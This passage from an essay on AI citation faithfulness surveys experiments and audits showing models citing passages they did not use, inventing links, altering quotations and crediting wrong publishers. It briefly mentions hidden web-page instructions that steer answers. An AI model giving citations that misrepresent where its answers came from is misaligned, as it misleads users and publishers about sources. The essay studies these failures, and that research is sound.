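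Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and allowed only one citation per sentence. They also checked how often the model cited each passage without the planted words. This control matters most for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited such passages somewhere in 100% of the new answers without the planted words and in 79% to 90% with them, so the planted words did not make these citations more frequent.

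When the researchers altered a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the model switched its citation to that passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on web text. For example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

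Khan and Bhuyan's result supports the conclusion that four matching words can change which passage the model cites. This is narrower than their inference that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article both times, in which case its first citation was faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another reading, since they had told the model to answer from the passages, and the cartoon passage did contain the words once they were planted there.

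They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on web text. This is unsurprising, since an agent earned its reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cited.

### Deleting passages

Another way to find out whether a model relied on a passage is to remove it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of passages or sentences and measure how probable the model then finds its original statement. They convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a linear formula. For three passages it is

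log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w_A·v_A + w_B·v_B + w_C·v_C

Here v_A is 1 if passage A is present and 0 if it is missing, and likewise for B and C. The constant b is the estimate with no passages, and the weights w are the passages' scores.

Suppose a model writes that Gascoigne practised flower arranging before she started sculpture. Passage C contains only the gallery's opening hours and never affects the result. The table gives invented probabilities for three situations, with log-odds in brackets.

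| | A states the fact, B hints at it | A and B both state it | The model already knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B present | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| Only A present | 0.73 (1) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| Only B present | 0.12 (−2) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| Neither present | 0.02 (−4) | 0.02 (−4) | 0.95 (3) |
| **Score for A** | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Score for B** | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Score for C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

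If every combination of passages counts equally, a passage's score is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. In the first situation, A's score is 2 − (−3) = 5. The actual method also pushes small weights to zero, so it needs few deletions. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to identify which two of the 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

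The second situation shows why the method deletes random sets. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. A test that deleted one passage at a time would score both at zero, although the statement depends on having at least one of them. SelfCite's reward is also based on deleting text.

The third situation is harder to interpret. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a statement from pre-training to get no attribution to any passage, as happens here. But scores of zero show only that the model could have made the statement from memory, without the passages. It may still have taken the fact from A.

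### Changing a fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models answer from memory or from the passages they are given by making the two disagree. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and its passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked again. In one case they changed the date of the Seljuk Empire's founding to 1866. The model still wrote 1037, the correct date, and cited two of the altered passages. In another case it wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, as the altered text said, so its citation was faithful even though the date was plainly wrong.

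The table covers the cases in which the answer clearly followed either the original number or the new one.

| Model | Parameters | Answers that kept the original number | Share of these with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
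| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence that an answer came from the passages.

These rates depend on how believable the false number is. The largest Qwen model kept the original date in 8.5% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figure is the better guide to normal use. The same model often repeated the false date but warned that it looked wrong, which the researchers counted as using the passage. An early version of the test left the true date in some passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. All six models are small by current standards, and larger ones may rely on memory more often or notice more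 of the conflicts.

A model can use a passage even when it could produce the answer without one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. A zero score in a deletion test therefore does not prove that a statement came from memory. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to separate the two kinds of claim, it did no better than chance.

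Entailment models also did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. In ordinary use, therefore, even a perfect support check could not tell whether the model had relied on the passage. This does not fully explain the result here, because the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory. A careful human reader would have noticed these contradictions, so the entailment models were also missing them.

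### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a bracket for a citation.

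The model's decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important factors. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the network involved in this decision by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the answers barely changed. Citing and answering may therefore be partly separate, parallel processes, which would also explain why Khan and Bhuyan could move a citation without changing the answer. However, van Dort and Heuss studied only one model, with very simple documents.

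### Citing during or after writing

If citations are unreliable evidence of a statement's origin, it may seem better to add them after writing, when a system can search for the best support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, and recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses. On one set of general questions, the more advanced method of citing afterwards found 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. In a fact-checking task, citing while writing produced more accurate citations (94% to 75%) but found far fewer of the expected sources.

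All of these scores measure whether a source supports a statement, so they give no reason to think that citations added afterwards show where the statement came from. By Wallat and colleagues' definition, such citations are faithful only if the model had already used the source. A system could instead indicate when it is relying on memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) proposes letting a model cite its own prior knowledge as well as the passages it receives. A citation to prior knowledge gives readers no page to check, but it does alert them that they need to look for a source.

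### Tracing statements to the training data

Information a model produces from memory also has a source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for the model's exact words (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). The developers built it for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For one of these models, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. It is this fast because the developers sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words.

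OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long or unusual, and shows up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found documents with the same words. This proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the fact from any of those documents, or even that the documents support the statement, since the surrounding text may deny it. The developers warn against treating the matches as causes or as citations.

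This kind of search fails when the text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 study, changed the names of variables and functions in code and tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the original source. It did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces found in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrase should cause the same problem, since a sentence like "Seattle put up the Space Needle for the 1962 fair" states the same fact in different words.

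Influence methods can in principle find a source that shares no wording with the statement. They estimate how a model's loss on a statement would change if it had trained without a particular example. In the notation that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, the influence of a training example z on a statement z′ is

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss on z. H describes how the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters. Roughly, an example is influential if learning it would change the parameters in a way that makes the statement more probable. For large models H is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

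Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximate influence methods on small models. They trained a second model without the sentences that expressed a given fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, to confirm that the first model had learned the fact from those sentences. They then checked whether the methods could find them. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact. Some of those without it may still have influenced the model, since a model can also learn from related sentences.

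In larger models too, the training documents that influence a statement can differ from those that support it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied an influence method to the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. The method outperformed earlier influence methods, but keyword search was still better at finding documents that stated a given fact. Influence and support aligned more closely as models improved.

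A widely known fact may have no single origin. If thousands of documents name Berlin as Germany's capital, removing any one of them from the training data would change almost nothing, so each has near-zero influence, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. This is the problem of passages A and B on a larger scale. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts with known sources and found that redundant documents made attribution less accurate. Tracing is more promising for rare facts and distinctive wording.

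### When does the origin matter?

Someone who wants to know the moon's diameter does not need to know where the model got its answer, as long as the cited source supports it. A reliable astronomy page is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. The same is true for someone checking whether a contract meets a legal requirement, provided they can understand the law and judge whether it supports the claim.

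The reply is weaker when the evidence is mixed. A model that already has an answer can search for a page that agrees with it, and on a disputed question it will usually find one, as in Gao and colleagues' example of the outdated article about peaches. The reader can verify that the cited page supports the statement and still not learn that better pages contradict it. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be too complex for a simple check of whether they support a statement, so users need to know whether the model used them to produce its answer.

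The origin of a statement also matters for predicting what a model will do next. Suppose a company's assistant correctly answers that customers have 30 days to return a purchase, and cites the current policy. If the model took the number from the policy, changing the document to 14 days should change the answer. If it took the number from memory, it may still give 30 days and cite a page that now says 14. Changing the number in a test copy of the policy would show which source the model used, whereas checking that the current policy supports the answer would not.

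A developer tracing the cause of a bad answer may need to find a passage that influenced the answer without supporting it. The model may have misread the passage, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page to control the answer. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked such hidden instructions as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

Worledge and colleagues list paying authors as another use of attribution that depends on which sources contributed to an answer. A model's answer may agree with an article that had no part in producing it, and may have been shaped by authors whose work doesn't support it.

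## How often do the citations of assistants in use hold up?

In recent audits of AI assistants and research agents, most cited links opened, but the pages often did not support the claims. How often the pages failed to support the claims depended on the system, the questions and how the auditors counted.

### Election questions

The newest audits date from the months before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Most measured whether answers were right, not whether the citations supported them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards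 may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, also recorded which sources models cited. In June 2026, they asked six models with web search 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and analysts compared the models' answers to those 15 with official information. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 12% were wrong or outdated, and the rest left out something a voter would need. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%.

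The kind of source a model cited was not clearly related to whether its answer was right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well, though they cited very different numbers and mixes of sources. Muse Spark often cited Facebook and Instagram, and its answers were wrong about as often with those citations as without them. But de la Fuente and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers, so some of the outdated answers may have accurately repeated outdated pages.

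The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, looked for bad citations when it tested the major chatbots on conspiracy theories about elections. Its vice president, Lawrence Norden, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that every chatbot had disputed every theory. Even so, a third of the responses had a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults. By these rounded figures, about half of the responses with bad citations had no factual error. A reader who followed a bad link in one of those might have wrongly concluded that the answer was false.

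### Research reports

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked citations directly in *Cited but Not Verified*. They ran 14 models on 130 research questions, using their own research agent, which searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the pages. An AI judge decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. The table shows seven of the models.

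| Model | Links that opened | Pages on topic | Pages that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of the pages GPT-5.4 linked to did not support the claim, but someone who clicked on the links and glanced at the pages would have found almost nothing wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but these do not necessarily cite sources more accurately. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5.

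Citations became less reliable when agents could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on the agent's actions, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine information from many pages.

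*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers some support for this idea. It traces bad citations to the agents responsible in research systems where several agents pass material to one another. Most of the agents made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was wrong citations for the coordinating agent and invented content for the agents below it.

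Two of Onweller and colleagues' rules probably make their figures lower than a human reader's would be. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program applies it to all the preceding sentences without citations, even if it belongs only to the last one. The judge also checks each page separately. A sentence that gives Hillary's and Norgay's years of birth and cites a different page for each could therefore fail twice. Longer searches probably lead to more sentences that combine pages, so this second rule may explain part of the fall.

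### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the assistants gave to 30 questions about the news in May and June 2025. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers. This category includes answers with no source as well as claims that the cited page does not support. The rate of serious sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

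Gemini's rate was so high partly because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, it also credited a news organisation in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. The EBU suspects that its wording contributed to this, because each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. But the other assistants received the same request, and none did this in more than 4% of answers.

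The companies have since replaced at least some of these models. The BBC's part of the audit used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a year later the default free models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There may not have been another round yet, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in July 2026.

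CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a different kind of test, published in March 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers asked eight AI search tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of 200 articles from 20 publishers. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, and the tools rarely admitted uncertainty, according to Nolan (2025) in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*. Formal agreements between AI companies and publishers did not prevent the errors, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. The test measured whether a tool could find the source of a known text. People more often ask a question and receive an answer with links, and the 60% figure does not show how often those links fail.

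Liu and colleagues conducted the earliest of these audits in 2023, and defined citation recall and precision for it. Across four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and NeevaAI, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision). Precision ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% among the engines. Bing Chat has since become Copilot, and NeevaAI has closed.

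### How citations fail

The EBU's journalists found examples of five kinds of error.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The page does not exist | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that had never existed. |
| The page does not contain the claim | Perplexity wrote that a German news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited page did not. |
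| The page contains the claim but is unreliable | Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column. |
| The quotation is altered | Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside quotation marks. |
| The answer credits the wrong publisher | Gemini credited CBC News with a claim about the Los Angeles fires and linked to NPR. |

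Missing pages are the easiest citation failures to detect. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses cited by ten systems from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses did not open. They then searched for the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those with no archived copy, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's total, had probably never existed, although a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

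The other dead links led to real pages that had gone offline. These made up about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, but none of those from four of OpenAI's simpler search models. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A model can't prevent this, but it can check whether a page is still online. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

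Such a tool can't detect when a cited page exists but doesn't contain the claim, which was a far more common fault in Onweller and colleagues' reports. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give the impression of thorough research. In one answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from a Belgian broadcaster but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

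Unreliable pages are harder to catch, because the cited page does support the claim. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a similar problem a year later. However, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. A reliable page may also not be the best one available. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers about elections and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

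In the EBU's audit, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had serious problems with the quotations. Commercial assistants could easily prevent altered quotations by quoting only exact passages, as GopherCite did.

Wrongly crediting a publisher also harms that publisher. The Swedish broadcaster SVT objected when Gemini listed it among Viktor Orbán's critics, because it had only reported what they said. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

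### Why the rates cannot be compared

Citation precision averaged 74.5% in Liu and colleagues' 2023 test, and the stronger models in Onweller and colleagues' 2026 test scored between 39% and 77%. The tests differed too much to show whether citations have become less reliable. Only Liu and colleagues gave some credit for partial support, and the systems they tested wrote short answers to search queries, while the 2026 systems wrote long reports.

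The studies also count different things. Liu and colleagues' precision is a share of citations, Rao and colleagues' rates are shares of web addresses, and the EBU's are shares of whole answers. If 10% of citations are bad, independently of each other, 57% of answers with eight citations contain at least one bad citation. Even two rounds of the same research can differ in this way. In the BBC's first round, Nieman Lab reported, 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the cited article. The EBU's 12% is a share of answers with quotations and includes only serious problems, so it isn't directly comparable with the BBC's 13%.

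A study's definition of failure can change the result even more. In the EBU's audit, 45% of answers had a serious problem, but 81% had some problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that four chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time in a study by Forum AI. An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but less than 36% contained a factual error.

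The choice of questions also affects error rates. In the EBU's audit, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had serious problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed, so their error rates are probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a project that put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. Chatbots also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

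Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Among answers that the BBC evaluated, the share with serious problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. But the BBC tested mostly paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, and the questions were somewhat different. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Do people follow the links?

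Most people seem to use the links rarely. In a survey described by Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to them. People may click less than they say. When the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, people who saw a Google AI summary clicked on a link in it in only 1% of visits. The two figures are compatible, since someone who clicks once a month may truthfully say that they click on links. People may also be less inclined to check a search summary than a long answer from a chatbot.

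Citations can nevertheless raise trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 24,000 conversations in which people could compare two AI search systems. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims.

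*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey which found that readers' trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. Relying on the brand is reasonable if the publisher made the claim, but it misleads readers when an assistant credits a respected broadcaster with something it never reported, as Gemini often did in the EBU's audit.

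Google's researchers hoped that sources would let LaMDA's users judge whether a source was reliable and whether the model had reproduced it faithfully. Readers can often judge reliability from the publisher's name. To check faithfulness, they have to open the page and find the claim. Few people do this, and many current citations would fail the check.

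## Does training for groundedness give a model's statements a descriptive function?

When LaMDA changed "He is 31 years old right now" to "He is 35 years old right now", the new sentence looked like a description of Rafael Nadal. If a crack in a wall happened to form the same words, it would look like a description too, but nobody would call the crack right or wrong about Nadal's age. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's sentences are more like a person's statements or more like the crack. According to Butlin and Viebahn, the answer may depend on how developers trained the model.

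### Functions that come from history

An etiological function is a job that something has because of its past. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the standard example of the heart. Hearts still exist because past hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is their function. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that is not their function because the sound did not help keep animals alive.

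A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump is defective because its function is still to pump. Carmakers keep fitting fuel gauges because the needle moves with the fuel level, which lets drivers refuel in time. If the needle sticks at "full" while the tank runs dry, the gauge is wrong. An output has a descriptive function if its function, like the needle's, is to correspond to how things are.

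The philosopher Ruth Millikan applied this idea to language, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains her work and extends it to language models. Whether a thing with a function describes anything depends on how it performs that function. A heart has a function but describes nothing. A honeybee's dance gets other bees to fly to nectar, and it works because features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location. A dance that sends bees to an empty field is therefore mistaken.

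For Millikan, declarative sentences work in the same way. Their function is to give hearers beliefs, and they perform it by corresponding to states of affairs. This practice lasts because it benefits both speakers and hearers. If declarative sentences were nearly always false, hearers would stop believing them and speakers would have little reason to use them. A particular sentence can be false, or fail to convince anyone, without losing its function, because the function comes from the history of sentences of that type.

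### The argument from training

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can assert something only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the people it deals with can sanction it. Only the first requirement matters here. The reason for it is that an assertion resembles a till receipt rather than a shopping list. Both may read "milk, eggs, bread", but if the list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the shopper has made a mistake, whereas if the receipt doesn't match, the receipt is wrong.

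Butlin and Viebahn's argument about training has roughly the following form. They make the claims in steps 1, 4 and 6 themselves. Steps 2, 3 and 5 are a reconstruction of the reasoning that connects those claims.

1. To assert anything, a system must produce outputs with descriptive functions.
2. A system's outputs have descriptive functions if, and only if, the process that shaped the system made it the way it is partly because its earlier outputs corresponded to how things are.
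3. Pre-training keeps whatever makes the actual next token more probable, whether or not the resulting sentences are true.
4. The outputs of a model with only pre-training therefore lack descriptive functions, and the model cannot assert anything.
5. Fine-tuning for groundedness or correctness keeps some changes to a model partly because they make its statements correspond to how things are.
6. A model with this fine-tuning may therefore produce outputs with descriptive functions.

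The reconstruction draws on a summary by Williams and Bayne (2024). *Chatting with Bots* reports Butlin and Viebahn's view that a pre-trained model's outputs might have only the function of being statistically probable, while suitable fine-tuning may give outputs the function of being true or informative. The reconstruction also draws on Butlin's earlier work, which used an etiological account of meaning. According to Grindrod, Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting words concerns only the relations between words, and therefore doubted that a model's outputs could be meaningful. Butlin has since modified this position.

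The pre-trained version of LaMDA wrote that Alexander McQueen "was also murdered in February 2010". If step 4 is right, this sentence was a probable continuation of the conversation, and may have been a good one, rather than a failed description of McQueen's death. A reader who believed it would still have been misled about how he died.

Step 5 is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the training actually rewarded. LaMDA's training gives several reasons to doubt it.

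### Matching a source or matching the world

In the Nadal example, the model receives a search result that contains "35" and learns to predict a reply that contains "35". It can do this by copying the number, without keeping track of anything about Nadal. Perhaps, then, the function of the reply is to match the source.

A reply can't fulfil both possible functions when the source is wrong. Nadal turned 36 in June 2022. If a crowdworker had looked up his age the next day and found an outdated page, the corrected reply would probably have said 35, and the training would have made 35 more probable, with nothing in the procedure to detect the error.

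The best reply is that a gauge can describe the fuel level through an intermediary. In many cars, a float in the fuel tank moves an arm, which changes the electric current that controls the needle. If the float sticks, the needle shows the float's position correctly, but the driver says the gauge is wrong about the fuel. Carmakers use floats only because floats normally rise and fall with the fuel. In the same way, Google had people consult sources because good sources normally agree with the facts. Thoppilan and colleagues define groundedness in terms of "authoritative" sources, and the raters who measured it had to judge whether replies were factually correct.

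People also depend on intermediaries. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from others, yet their statements are still about uranium.

This reply works only if the developers wanted agreement with the sources partly as a way to get agreement with the world. In the task where He and colleagues gave models a list of false claims, a model succeeded by repeating that Oscar Wilde had discovered quantum mechanics. A model trained only on tasks like that would have the function of matching the list, since the truth of the claims would not have affected its success.

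LaMDA's case is less clear. Only the crowdworkers' wording affected the parameter updates, but Google also considered accuracy when it decided what data to collect and whether the result was an improvement. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related distinction between a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, and its ultimate functions, the broader goals that prediction serves. If the parameter updates alone determined function, the reply's function would be to match a source or a crowdworker's wording. By the same reasoning, the fuel gauge's function would be to respond to an electric current. In both cases, the wider history of development is a better guide to function.

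Even in the wider history, truth was not the only aim, because Thoppilan and colleagues also wanted replies that users could cross-check, and they left it partly to users to judge whether a source was reliable. A reply that faithfully repeats a bad page serves that aim by showing the user where to check the claim. LaMDA's sourced replies may therefore have two functions, to describe the world and to report what a source contains. A reply that accurately repeats an outdated page would fail at the first but succeed at the second.

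### Satisfying the raters

Another possibility is that the replies have the function of winning people's approval. In the first round of fine-tuning, a false statement that raters would accept did as well as a true one. GopherCite's raters later accepted its answer that Red Bull gives people wings.

Millikan's account suggests an answer to the objection that LaMDA's replies had to affect raters. Signs normally serve their function by affecting someone, and a bee's dance would be useless if other bees did not respond to it. If raters approved of replies because they had looked up the claims and found them accurate, then accuracy shaped the model through their approval, much as the location of nectar shaped the dance through the other bees' behaviour.

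Accuracy probably explained a good deal of the approval for the research examples, because crowdworkers read search results before rewriting a reply. It explained much less of the approval in the quality ratings, because the raters relied on common sense and also judged whether a reply made sense in context. Yet the training round that used the quality ratings produced about two-thirds of LaMDA's gain in groundedness. So the training that did more to make LaMDA's statements accurate gives a weaker reason to say that accuracy is their function.

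Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a clearer case, in which judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The model succeeds by being accurate, as long as the judges can recognise accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy. For LaMDA, that would mean simple factual questions of the sort crowdworkers looked up.

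### Interesting replies and invented lives

LaMDA's ranking formula had a term for interestingness but none for truth. Suppose the model drafts two replies about Rosalie Gascoigne, with the following invented probabilities.

| Draft | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: she was a sculptor who worked in Australia | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.76 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 3.76 |
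| False: she inspired Joan Miró | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.70 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 4.00 |

The false draft ranks higher because it is more interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues say they wanted interesting replies for their own sake, not to keep users talking, and fine-tuned LaMDA did score higher than crowdworkers on interestingness.

But one thing can have several functions. A newspaper editor chooses stories that will interest readers, and the stories still serve to report what happened. Interestingness becomes a serious problem only where it outweighs accuracy and nothing later corrects the result. LaMDA's research step came later and removed the real draft's claim about Miró. The objection is therefore strongest for statements that LaMDA sent to users without looking anything up.

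Crowdworkers approved persona claims such as "I baked three cakes last week" without checking them, even though these claims have the same grammatical form as "Julius Caesar was born in 100 BC". The training therefore gave a descriptive function to at most some of LaMDA's declarative sentences.

This is less damaging than it may seem, because human speakers also use declarative sentences for different purposes. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots appear to switch between modes such as stating, recommending and pretending, and that people mind a chatbot's false statements less when they have asked it for a short story. LaMDA's crowdworkers researched only claims that went beyond the persona, so the training examples contained the distinction the model would need to treat those claims differently from claims within the persona.

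However, the exemption from checking also covered some claims about the real world. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they excluded claims about "publicly unrecognized people", which includes invented characters but, taken literally, also includes real people who are not well known. If LaMDA had told a user that a certain dentist in Leeds trained in Dublin, the claim would have been about the world, but this rule would have exempted it from checking. The case for a descriptive function is therefore stronger for claims about Nadal than for claims about the dentist.

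### A small amount of training

The groundedness training used 49,000 turns of dialogue, a tiny amount compared with the pre-training data. Grindrod finds it odd to suppose that such a marginal procedure could make meaningless states meaningful. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it, so fine-tuning is not what made language models impressive.

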